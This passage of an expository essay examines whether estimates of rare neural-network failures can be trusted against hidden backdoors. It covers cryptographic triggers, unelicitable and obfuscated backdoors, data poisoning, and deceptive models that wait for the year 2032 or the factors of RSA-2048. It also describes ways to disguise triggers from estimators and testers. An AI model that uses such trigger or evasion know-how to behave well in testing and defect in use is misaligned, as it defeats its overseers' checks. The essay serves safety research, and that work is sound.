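The calculation also combines p, which cryptography can bound, with q, which somebody has to guess. If the true value of q is one in a hundred, the total is too low by a factor of ten, however precisely p is estimated.

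### Unelicitable backdoors in language models

Researchers have also applied cryptographic triggers to language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claimed that the backdoor was unelicitable, meaning that without the trigger, even someone with full access to the weights could not find an input that makes the model show its hidden behaviour.

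The theory predicts that a search for the backdoor in such a model will fail. An elicitation method is a process for producing inputs, and if it runs without the key, its inputs are natural. ARC proposes treating a red team as a distribution over the inputs it might try, and estimating how likely the team is to find a failure. For an unelicitable backdoor that probability is close to zero, so an estimate close to zero is correct, but the failed search is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

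As with the signature backdoor, someone might still notice a suspicious mechanism in the weights, or remove it, without finding an input that triggers it.

Later work bears on who could become a key-holder. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that a defender can relearn any trigger rule that an attacker installed through training labels, so an attacker who controls only the labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. The paper tests this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker tried to train each model to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the input, a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, satisfied a secret rule.

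The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule depended on the remainder when a sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, was divided by 1024. Half of all lists satisfied each rule, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. A defender who trained on as many labelled examples recovered the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. On the hard rule, the attacker scored 50 or 51 per cent and the defender 48 to 51 per cent. The attacker's models still scored 82 to 87 per cent on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

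Sixteen numbers are too few for the hard rule to be cryptographically secure. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, and the claim about every efficient training method depends on the proof. The proof also does not rule out some methods, such as editing the weights, tampering with the randomness of training, or designing training inputs around the key.

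This leaves fewer people to count in the yearly calculation. An outsider who slips mislabelled examples into a training set can plant an ordinary trigger, but can't use them to plant one as secure as a digital signature. The seller, an employee who can edit the weights, or someone who replaces the file on its way to the buyer could still plant one that secure.

### An estimator that always returns zero

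The obvious objection is that it is too easy to be right about Snoogle's network. If the clean network almost never fails, a program that ignores its input and prints "0" is also right, to within a negligible amount. It would be equally accurate for many networks that nobody has tampered with. The bank therefore can't tell from the program's success whether it can estimate probabilities.

The strength of this objection depends on how one measures error. Suppose a four-digit combination lock opens on exactly one of its 10,000 combinations, so a random combination opens it with probability 10⁻⁴. Someone who has never touched the lock guesses that this probability is zero. Her absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the truth, is only 0.0001. A tester who tries random combinations and uses the fraction that work as an estimate needs 9,999 attempts before her expected squared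 error is as low as the guesser's.

An error on a logarithmic scale measures how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth. The two measures can rank the same guesses in opposite orders:

| Estimate for the lock | Absolute error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0009 | 1 factor of ten |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 0.0001 | 4 factors of ten |
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

The estimate 10⁻³ has the largest absolute error of the three, but it has the smallest logarithmic error because it comes closest to how often the lock will open if many people try it. The same difficulty affects ordinary sampling of very rare failures, which Hilton, in the talk *Low probability estimation*, compares to guessing a constant.

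Switching to a logarithmic scale rules out an estimator that always returns zero, but it also weakens the case for this view. The two networks' failure probabilities can differ by a negligible amount and still be many factors of ten apart, and no efficient estimator that relies on queries can reliably detect that gap. The signature backdoor can therefore supply the pair of networks that an impossibility result needs on a purely logarithmic scale.

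A defender of the estimate can answer that such gaps have no practical consequence. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ per input adds less than 10⁻⁸ to the yearly risk. The bank needs to know the right power of ten if failures might actually happen, but otherwise it only needs to know that the probability is below some threshold.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way of scoring estimates that can express this preference. If p is the true probability and r is the estimate, the penalty is

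L = ∫ₚʳ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The exponent α controls how much more heavily the score penalises an underestimate than an overestimate, and the small positive number ε keeps the penalty finite when r is zero. The score is "proper", meaning that an estimator minimises its expected penalty by reporting its best estimate.

With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided the infinity by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice.

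With α = 2 and a positive ε, the penalty for an estimate of zero is p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε). Parulekar and Liu recommend an ε well below the rarest probability in the test set. The bank could instead set it at the floor, 10⁻²⁰. An estimate of zero for a network that fails once in a million inputs would mislead the bank, and the penalty would be about 10¹⁴. If the clean network never fails, zero is a good estimate for its signature-triggered version, and the penalty would be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

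This also suggests how to test whether an estimator's answer of zero is credible. The bank should give the estimator both the signature-triggered network and one that fails about once in a million inputs, and check that its answers differ. The checksum backdoor can serve as the second network. With 20 groups of coordinates and inputs whose signs are random, its trigger fires with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in 1,050,000 inputs. At a billion queries a day, it would fail about 950 times daily.

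A tester with 10,000 samples would see no failures from the checksum network about 99 per cent of the time, so she would probably report zero for both networks, as the constant estimator certainly would. An estimator that reads the weights could identify the 20 conditions that must all hold, each with probability one half, and multiply the probabilities. For the signature network, it would have to estimate what share of random strings pass verification. It would not need to find a string that passes, just as nobody needs to invert SHA-256 to estimate how often it produces a particular output.

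The cryptography does not prevent an estimator from passing this test. The checksum trigger fires often enough that a few million random queries would expose it, so the two networks can be distinguished. If an estimator gives about 10⁻⁶ for one network and almost zero for the other, its near-zero estimate at least depends on which network it is given.

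## The view that the estimate covers the wrong inputs

An estimator that passed this test would still estimate the failure rate only on the inputs the bank had specified. The bank will use its classifier on later inputs, which may differ from those even if nobody has a signing key. On this view, an estimate of almost zero can be correct but misleading, because a trigger that hardly ever occurs in today's inputs may become common when the world changes.

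### A date, a factorisation and a signature

Hilton describes a model that works out the current year from its inputs, for instance from the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different.

Before 2032, this trigger fires only when the model gets the year wrong. A novelist might paste in a chapter set in 2032, and the model might treat it as news. No theorem limits how often this happens, so suppose it happens once in a trillion inputs. At a billion queries a day, the model would fail about twice between October 2026 and the end of 2031. On 1 January 2032 it would fail about a billion times. The one-in-a-trillion estimate would be right for five years and then become wrong without anyone attacking the model or changing its weights.

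The bank could instead ask how often the model fails across all the inputs it will receive in its working life. If the model answers the same number of queries each year from 2027 to 2036, it fails on half of them. The bank needs this figure, but nobody can sample from the distribution of those inputs in 2026, because newspapers from 2032 do not exist yet.

In an older example from Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. The model can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying, but finding one is far beyond anyone's current ability. If each factor has 1,024 bits, the probability that a random string of that length is one of them is 2⁻¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

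Someone with a better algorithm or a large quantum computer may one day factor the number used in the trigger and publish the result. The factors would then appear in news reports, lecture notes and homework, and the model would fail on inputs from people who had never heard of the trigger.

The bound for signatures is an average over random keys, but RSA-2048 is a single fixed number. A short program that prints its factors exists, though nobody knows how to write it. The tiny probability therefore depends on what people have computed so far.

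A signature trigger is better protected against changes in the inputs. The unforgeability bound already covers whatever produces ordinary inputs in 2032, so new users and topics make no difference. Apart from the key-holder and leaked signed inputs, the remaining danger is that someone gains enough computing power to forge signatures. This danger resembles Christiano's example. If Snoogle used RSA signatures with a 2,048-bit public key, anyone who factored the number in that key could sign any input.

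| Trigger | Probability on today's inputs | What would raise it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2032 | Small, with no proven bound | The calendar | Time |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ per random guess | Someone factors the number and publishes the result | Computing power or a better algorithm |
| Valid signature | At most about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at 128-bit security, with a fixed chance per input | Someone signs inputs | The secret key |

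The case against relying on the estimate is therefore strongest for the date trigger and weakest for the signature trigger, where the concern is mostly the risk from the key-holder.

### How far the test can be from the risk in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how large a tester's error can be when triggers are rare in testing and common in use. The trigger fires with probability at most ε on test inputs and at least δ on inputs in use. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference in average loss between triggered inputs and all others.

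A tester runs the model on m random test inputs, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in use. She may have either a safe model or one with a trigger. The two behave identically on inputs without the trigger, and on triggered inputs their outputs never coincide. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, her expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger fires on one in a million test inputs and on half the inputs in use, and L is 1. After 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.124. In 99 cases out of 100 the tester sees no triggered input, so she has to give the same estimate for a model that never fails and a model that fails on half the inputs in use. But if she reported the failure rate on the test inputs as zero, she would be off by at most one in a million.

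These figures assume the tester draws her inputs at random. Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. To defeat her, he uses a random hash function to spread the trigger over all possible inputs, so that any input she tries has probability ε of firing it. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the same example.

This second bound is small because the scattered trigger is as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava shows that it fires with probability exactly ε on any fixed distribution, averaged over the choice of hash function. A change in the world would make the trigger more common only by chance. He concludes that a large gap between testing and use requires "privileged deployment information", which means that whoever produces the later inputs knows something the tester doesn't.

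That conclusion holds for his scattered triggers but not for triggers in general. In one of his own examples, a company tests a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and then sells it to someone in a snowy region. Nobody in that example has a secret, and the date trigger doesn't require one either, since 2032 will arrive whatever the tester knows. She could also test for snow as soon as she thought of it, which is the main practical advantage of choosing her own inputs.

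For the case with a secret, Srivastava uses a one-way function f that only someone with a secret "trapdoor" can invert. Each input has two halves, x and r, and the trigger fires when f(r) = x. If both halves are random strings of n bits, this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone with the trapdoor can instead compute the matching r for each x, and the trigger then fires every time. (For this to work, f has to reach every x.)

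This trigger is weaker than a signature. A tester who could compute f could pick r first and set x = f(r), so Srivastava has to assume that the tester can't compute f, which excludes anyone who reads f from the weights. His assumptions are also too weak for his proof. If f is textbook RSA, a tester who knows nothing about the key can fire the trigger by setting both x and r to 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Signatures avoid both problems because forging one is infeasible even with the public key.

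Looking inside the model does not remove the difficulty either. Srivastava analyses a probe that uses the model's internals to predict whether the trigger has fired, and gives a formula for how many samples it needs. Some of those samples must come from actual use, and a tester who had them could run the model on them and count the failures without the probe. His correction for the probe's errors is also wrong in general. If the probe is right 80 per cent of the time, a tenth of inputs are triggered, and the loss is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on the rest, the formula gives a loss on triggered inputs of 0.40 instead of 1, however much data the tester collects.

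The first bound is still sound, because tests on one distribution cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only on another. To detect such behaviour, the tester has to get later inputs or something like them.

### Making inputs that have not arrived yet

In an appendix to *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that an estimate for a fixed distribution may be a very poor guide to how often a model will fail "in practice". Adversarial training has the same problem, because a red team also has to guess which inputs will matter. ARC offers two partial remedies.

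The simpler approach is to add noise to the training inputs to spread them over a wider range. If Hilton's model looked only at a four-digit year, random digits would produce 2032 about once in 10,000 tries, and ordinary sampling would expose the trigger. With enough noise, the distribution becomes uniform over all possible inputs, including any that cause a catastrophe. But most of the catastrophic inputs might be gibberish that no user would type, and the factors of RSA-2048 would still have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. ARC thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in use.

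The other remedy uses the red team's methods for producing realistic inputs, such as having another AI system rewrite the training data or create new inputs. Developers can treat any such method as a distribution over inputs and estimate how likely an input drawn from it is to cause a failure.

Hilton applies this to the date trigger. A fake newspaper from 2032 has to name a president, and an intelligent model may notice if the name is implausible. The tester doesn't know the right name, so she picks it and the other details at random. Suppose the model checks five details, and the tester draws each from a list of 100, only one of which the model would accept. The model would accept all five in one of every 10¹⁰ articles on average. She would almost certainly miss the trigger with 100,000 samples, but an estimator that found the five checks inside the model could multiply their probabilities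 to get this rate.

This only works if the lists include acceptable answers. A member of Hilton's audience doubted that testers could find such a distribution, and pointed out that nobody would have predicted humans' taste for ice cream. Another asked why the failure rate on an ordinary distribution should reveal anything about an adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training has to start from situations the testers can imagine, though he wasn't sure that this was a good answer. So the remedy makes the testers' task easier, because they no longer need a convincing article from 2032, but they still have to think of testing for that year.

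### Training against a tiny number

An estimate can be useful even if it doesn't match any real frequency, because developers can train the model to lower it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from the worry that a model might perform well on its training distribution and still behave unacceptably on some later input. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker doesn't have to find that input. In the version that the Alignment Research Center outlines, the attacker searches for the distribution on which the model is most likely to fail, while the developers train the model to be less likely to fail on it.

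A former ARC researcher objects that this would not work for RSA-2048. Any distribution that the attacker constructs before someone factors the number will give the right factors an astronomically small weight. Even a perfect estimator would then output an astronomically small failure probability, and training against it would not change the model's plan.

The figures support him. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format common in machine learning is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would round to zero. The developers could train on the logarithm of the probability, which is an ordinary-sized number, but then the trigger's contribution would be negligible next to the model's other failures. If the model also fails by accident once in 10⁴⁰ inputs, removing the trigger lowers the total failure probability by about one part in 10²⁶⁸.

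One possible answer from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to let the attacker describe a distribution even if she cannot sample from it. She could specify "pairs of numbers whose product is RSA-2048", and the model would fail on every input from that distribution. In a footnote, ARC requires that the allowed distributions include ones nobody can feasibly sample, so that developers can train the behaviour away before anyone factors the number. Hilton gives a similar example, the distribution of inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros.

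This would answer the objection about small numbers, but it requires an estimator that works on such distributions for trained networks, which nobody has yet. The attacker would also have to know which puzzle the model uses. She might learn that from the weights, if she recognised a computation that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with a stored value. Without such a clue, she would have to guess the puzzle from an unlimited number of possibilities.

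### Knowing the inputs "as well as the AI system"

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that its remedies will not catch every case of deceptive alignment. Suppose a model knows it will meet an input that gives it a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If the testers have never thought of that input, or can't make it, they can't find out how the model will respond. ARC suggests such a model might choose a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or predict the future from obscure sociological principles.

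ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. The testers would only have to include in the estimate whatever information the model has about the future. If the model assigns a 30 per cent chance to someone publishing the factors of RSA-2048 while the model is in use, an estimate based on the same information would put the chance of catastrophe at about 30 per cent, far above 10⁻³⁰⁸.

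For this to work, the testers have to get the forecast out of the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that they can, because training produced the model and so must have had the relevant information. ARC plans to capture this information by recording structure during training, using about as much compute as training itself. In the rough picture Michael Winer gives in his 2026 account for ARC, whenever the model learns a fact, the estimator learns it too, even one that no human knows, such as that a useful refrigerant will destroy the ozone layer.

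The former ARC researcher doubts that this makes the problem any easier. He says "what the model knows" could mean regularities that training has built into the weights, whether or not the model ever reasons about them. After a year at ARC, he says he still can't explain what it would mean to match that kind of knowledge. The phrase could instead mean a forecast that the model makes while planning, such as the 30 per cent above. That meaning is clear, but getting at such a forecast is an old problem with a new name.

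Eliciting latent knowledge is the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when it may have reasons not to. In ARC's standard illustration, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and learns from camera images. A thief who tampers with the cameras can take the diamond while the images still show it in place. The system may know that the diamond is gone, and its owners want it to tell them. Finding out when a model expects to strike is much the same task. The objection is that methods for estimating rare events don't help with this task, because they follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network, while the model's forecast appears in the particular computation where it makes its plan.

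ARC agrees that the two problems are closely related, but it thinks the help could go the other way. Even a thief who tampers skilfully with the vault's cameras might get caught once in a trillion times. Developers who could estimate that probability and train it down might get a system that protects the cameras, without ever having seen a sophisticated theft. This works only if the cameras have some chance of catching the thief on inputs the developers can describe. It doesn't help with the factorisation, where the developers can't produce the input that would expose the model.

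Matching the model's knowledge also helps only when the model has the relevant knowledge. Snoogle's classifier contains no forecast of when a signed application will arrive, because only Snoogle's staff and clients know when one is planned.

### Fixed inputs in the matching sampling principle

In 2025 the dispute moved to ARC's more formal work. The matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center sets out in *Competing with sampling*, combines the model and the catastrophe detector into one function M with weights θ. The function receives a context c and an input x, both strings of uniformly random bits. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than about the size of θ, such that

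E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

Here ε is an error tolerance that the user chooses, and E and Var stand for average and variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G may take about as long as running M that many times. G must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it means G must derive its answer from M's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If G runs M on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, but nothing in M's structure implies the same output elsewhere, G should add only those 100 cases to its total.

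The context is random so that G can't just copy the right answer out of the explanation. G has to answer many different questions about the same network, so the explanation has to describe the network's structure.

A critic of the principle objects that its formal statement leaves out the adversary. ARC's informal plan includes an attacker who searches for dangerous distributions, but in the formal statement x is uniform and its distribution is fixed before the estimator runs. A developer could therefore satisfy the principle and still have no protection against someone who knows more than she does about future inputs. The critic cites several of ARC's footnotes, but not all of them support the objection in the way he suggests.

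Footnote 15 explains why ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts c. If c could be any computer program, accuracy on every c would require G to analyse the worst possible program without any explanation of it. The critic reads the footnote as an admission that accuracy against a secret signal is "too much to ask for", but the footnote does not discuss signals that arrive in use. The formula does leave a gap like the one he has in mind, because contexts that contain a valid signature have almost no weight in the average. G could be completely wrong about them and still satisfy the inequality, provided that outputs on ordinary contexts vary enough for the inequality to allow such a small error.

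In footnote 6, ARC observes that M can handle realistic inputs by beginning with a generative model that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals, followed by the classifier the developer wants to study. The critic replies that this only moves the problem, because the generator becomes part of weights that an adversary may have chosen. That seems too pessimistic, since the developer picks the generator herself and the principle is supposed to hold for all weights. The footnote therefore extends the principle to every samplable distribution.

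The uniform inputs are therefore less restrictive than they look. The principle is limited mainly by the need for the developer to supply the generator, which nobody in 2026 can do for, say, the newspapers of 2032. It does not help with distributions that nobody can sample, such as factorisations of RSA-2048. Footnote 3 includes these distributions in the informal plan, but the critic is right that the formal statement leaves them out.

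ARC's results so far also assume fixed, simple input distributions. ARC reports an algorithm that competes with sampling on intersections of random half-spaces, with random points on a sphere as inputs. It also reports further progress on networks with Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs. In 2026 ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving its estimates, again for networks with random weights.

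### Learning about the inputs from data

Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center treats real-world inputs as a separate part of the programme. Developers care about a distribution something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", which they know only through examples. Someone has to count how often people ask for homework help rather than advice about relationships, because reasoning about a network can't reveal it.

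This seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer answers that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nobody has optimised the world in that way. Developers can therefore learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. He makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone tampers with the examples. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* makes the same distinction. According to the comment, ARC now expects to explain purely computational systems completely, so patterns known only from observation matter only when the data come from an unknown distribution.

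Winer gives a simple example in which the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Developers can estimate the mean from T samples, then calculate the network's average output over the resulting distribution. This method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does if they run the network on all the samples, but is smaller by a constant factor.

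The same example shows why rare failures are harder to predict. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network fails whenever an input exceeds 8. The failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10,000 samples, the estimated mean will typically be off by about 0.01, which changes the estimated failure probability by roughly 8 per cent. But if the mean later moves to 1, failures become about 2,000 times as frequent, and if it moves to 8, the network fails half the time. More samples from before the change would not help predict either increase.

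Correlations between features of the inputs can matter just as much. The former ARC researcher imagines a model that fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. It may be impossible to tell from the weights which is true, because the correlation depends on what people write in their prompts. He reports ARC's position that an estimate needs to reflect such a correlation only if the model does. He finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model, but he notes that it would leave developers unable to predict ordinary misbehaviour, since most models do not represent how often users will provoke them.

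Winer's argument that nature isn't trying to fool anyone is right about the homework questions, but it is less reassuring about a model that picks its own trigger. A deceptive model only needs to choose a feature of the world that will change after testing without anyone tampering with it, such as the date. To allow for this, developers would need a prior (an initial set of probabilities) for how the inputs will change over time as well as for what they look like now. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he thinks that within a few months it has turned a problem nobody knew how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions.

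## The view that other hidden triggers do defeat estimation

Even if the bank knows exactly which inputs its classifier will receive, and these inputs never change, a critic of estimation can argue that the signature trigger is too easy a case. It almost never fires without the key, so an estimator that overlooks it still gives the right answer. A hidden trigger that fired on one in a trillion or a quadrillion ordinary inputs would be harder to deal with, because it could be too rare for any test to find and still cause a failure in use.

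### A trigger too rare for testing but not for use

In an invented example, Snoogle builds a pseudorandom function into a network. The function is a keyed rule that turns each input into bits that look like coin flips to anyone without the key. The network computes 50 such bits for every input. It gives a disastrous answer if all 50 are zero and behaves perfectly otherwise.

The trigger fires on 2⁻⁵⁰ of inputs, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A billion random tests have about a one in a million chance of revealing it. If the network then processes 10¹⁵ inputs in use, the trigger has about a 59 per cent chance of firing at least once. Both figures assume that no input repeats, since a repeated input always gives the same 50 bits. The tester can't improve her odds by choosing inputs cleverly, because she can't predict the bits for any new input without the key.

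How much this matters depends on how heavily people use the network. At a billion queries a day, 10¹⁵ inputs would take about 2,700 years. A 40-bit trigger would be more dangerous at that rate:

| Bits that must be zero | Chance that a billion tests reveal the trigger | Chance that it fires in a year, at a billion queries a day | Chance that it fires over 10¹⁵ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
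| 40 | 1 in 1,100 | 28% | Almost certain |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 3,100 | 59% |
| 60 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 1,200 |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a deceptive model could behave well in training and catastrophically in use without receiving any signal, even if its inputs looked exactly the same in both. A model usually spends far more time in use than in training, so it could act catastrophically with a small constant probability, low enough to get through training but high enough that it would probably act eventually. The model could not choose when to act, but testers would have no unusual input to look for.

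An estimator that can only send queries has the same difficulty as the tester. Unless it sends roughly 10¹⁵ queries, it will almost always give the same estimate for this network as for one with no trigger.

### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The example does not conflict with the theorem that an undetectable backdoor changes the failure rate by only a negligible amount. "Negligible" describes how a rate shrinks as keys get longer. The bank has one network with one key length, so the theorem doesn't limit how much a backdoor could change that network's failure rate.

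Suppose Snoogle's key has 128 bits. The network could belong to a family in which the trigger needs 50 zero bits at every key length. The failure rate is then a constant 2⁻⁵⁰, which is not negligible. The backdoor is also detectable in the formal sense, because an efficient test may take any number of steps that is polynomial in the key length n. A test that made n⁸ queries would count as efficient, and at n = 128 it would make 2⁵⁶ queries and set off the trigger about 64 times.

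The same network could also belong to a family in which the number of zero bits grows with the key, from 50 for a 128-bit key to 100 for a 256-bit key. The failure rate is then negligible, and nobody limited to queries can detect the backdoor efficiently. The theorem holds for both families, and both include the network the bank bought, so the theorem can't show whether that network is safe.

The argument is less reassuring with actual numbers. If the honest network never fails, a tester who runs N random inputs on the backdoored one sees a failure with probability about N × p, where p is its failure rate. Suppose she has at most a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a failure in a billion runs. Then p is at most about 10⁻¹⁵, which still allows an average of one failure over 10¹⁵ inputs once the network is in use. The 50-bit trigger causes an average of 0.89 failures over that many inputs.

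A hidden trigger is therefore dangerous when it is very unlikely to fire during testing but has a significant chance of firing over the larger number of inputs in use. A 128-bit signature trigger does not meet the second condition, because it would not fire by accident under any realistic amount of use.

### Disguising the test

Someone who can read the weights has a much better chance of finding the 50-bit trigger, because the secret key must be somewhere in them. The network has to compute the 50 bits with a pseudorandom function, which, unlike a signature scheme, has no public key to use instead.

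If Snoogle doesn't hide the test, an estimator could find the 50 conditions and multiply their probabilities, as with the checksum trigger, to get the correct rate of 2⁻⁵⁰. An engineer could also copy the test out of the network and run it separately, which takes much less compute than running the whole network. At a billion tries a second, she would find an input that triggers the failure in about 13 days on average.

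Even a simple disguise can mislead some estimators. ARC gives the example of a two-layer network. The first layer computes a pseudorandom bit h(x), which is 1 for half of all inputs x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't analyze h will treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate that the network outputs 1 half the time.

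A few random tests would expose that mistake, but Snoogle could apply the same trick to a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger requires 100 bits to be zero, and 60 of them are disguised copies of the other 40. An estimator that treats all 100 as independent coin flips will give a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, when the true rate is 2⁻⁴⁰. At a billion queries a day, the network would fail about once every three years, and a billion tests would almost certainly not expose the error.

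Unlike the signature trigger, this trigger makes an estimate of almost zero wrong by enough to matter, on a fixed distribution and without a key-holder. ARC hopes that a better estimator would detect when two parts of a network do similar computations, and would then model h(x) as a single coin flip. Snoogle's task is to hide that similarity from every estimator.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

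Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic tool that rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. What an efficient estimator can learn from a rewritten program therefore depends on the original's size and what it computes, not on how it was written. Once rewritten, a trigger that openly reused 40 bits would look the same to such an estimator as an equally large trigger that computed the same thing but disguised the copies.

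Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use this tool to hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights. They assume that an honest seller trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before delivery, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. They prove that a dishonest seller can then deliver a backdoored network that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one. The backdoor is also non-replicable.

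The proof makes three assumptions:

- One-way functions exist.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Cryptographers have candidate constructions, whose security depends on unproven but widely accepted assumptions.
- The original network's output does not change too sharply when its input changes a little.

Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could have both properties. It is debatable whether a procedure that ends with obfuscation counts as natural. The guarantee depends on honest sellers obfuscating their networks too. If none did, a bank could treat any obfuscated network as suspicious.

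Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the differences between two programs only if they agree on every input, and a backdoored network disagrees with the honest one on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret string, called a seed, into a longer string that looks random. The backdoored network contains a test that an input can pass only if it includes the right seed. If a truly random string replaced the generator's output in this test, almost certainly no seed would pass. The backdoor could then never fire, so the network would agree with the honest one on every input, and obfuscation would make the two look alike. Since nobody can efficiently tell the generator's output from a random string, the real backdoored network also looks like the honest one.

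They also extend the result to language models, where the key-holder might hide the seed in a pattern of deliberate typos. That version assumes that a suitable way to hide messages in text exists, and it lacks non-replicability.

However, this backdoor doesn't invalidate an estimate of almost zero. Kalavasis and colleagues describe its changes to the model's behaviour as "essentially measure zero", meaning that they affect almost none of the inputs the model would ordinarily receive. The failure rates of the honest and backdoored networks therefore differ negligibly, as they do for the signature trigger.

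Snoogle could try to make the backdoor fire more often by leaving out the signature and shortening the seed to 50 bits. If the part of the input that should hold the seed were random, it would match about once in 2⁵⁰ inputs. But the proof assumes that the tester can't break the generator, and a 50-bit seed is too short to stop her. If one run of the network takes a trillion operations, a billion tests take 10²¹. With that much computing power, she could easily try all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) seeds on an ordinary generator. Obfuscation might still keep her from finding the backdoor, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, because its protection is strongest for triggers that are too rare to matter.

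The theorem is also far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such backdoors as "concretely inefficient". A seller might use cruder disguises that work well enough against existing estimators, but those would come without a proof.

A dishonest seller can do much more damage if the bank has no way to check the network's answers. Kalavasis and colleagues contrast their work with a 2021 paper by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which also used obfuscation and signatures. The model in that paper fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from a model that performs well on new data. A bank with a few fresh applications and the right decisions for them would notice the problem immediately, so the seller can deceive only a bank that has none. The theorem on undetectable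 backdoors requires an efficient failure detector C, which such a bank lacks.

### A function with at most one bad input

An estimator that can't determine whether a network has a hidden trigger must still give an answer. We can see what a sensible answer would be from ARC's example of two kinds of function that are hard to distinguish. One kind always returns 0, and the other returns 1 on a single input out of N.

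If both kinds are equally common, 1/(2N) is a better estimate than either possible true value, 0 or 1/N, even though it is never exactly right. An estimator that always returns 0 is off by 1/N half the time, so its average squared error is 1/(2N²). One that always returns 1/(2N) is always off by 1/(2N), so its average squared error is only 1/(4N²).

The estimate is also accurate for totals. Suppose N is 2⁵⁰, a result of 1 is a failure, and 1,000 banks each run such a function on 10¹⁵ random inputs. The estimated total is about 444 failures. The actual total would be about the same, because about 500 of the banks would have no failures and the other 500 would average 0.89 each.

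The 2 in 1/(2N) is there because half the functions have a bad input. If only one function in a thousand had a bad input, the best estimate would be 1/(1,000N). Nobody could work out the share of functions with a bad input from a single function, because it depends on where the functions come from.

ARC uses this example to rule out a tempting way to build estimators. Such an estimator would describe how likely each pattern of activity inside the network is, including only patterns that some real input would produce. Its estimate would be the exact failure rate for some distribution of inputs. For a function that always returns 0, that rate is 0 on every distribution. For a function with one bad input, the estimator could answer above 0 only if its description included that input, and it can't efficiently tell whether a function has one. It would therefore have to answer 0 in general and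 could never give the sensible estimate of 1/(2N).

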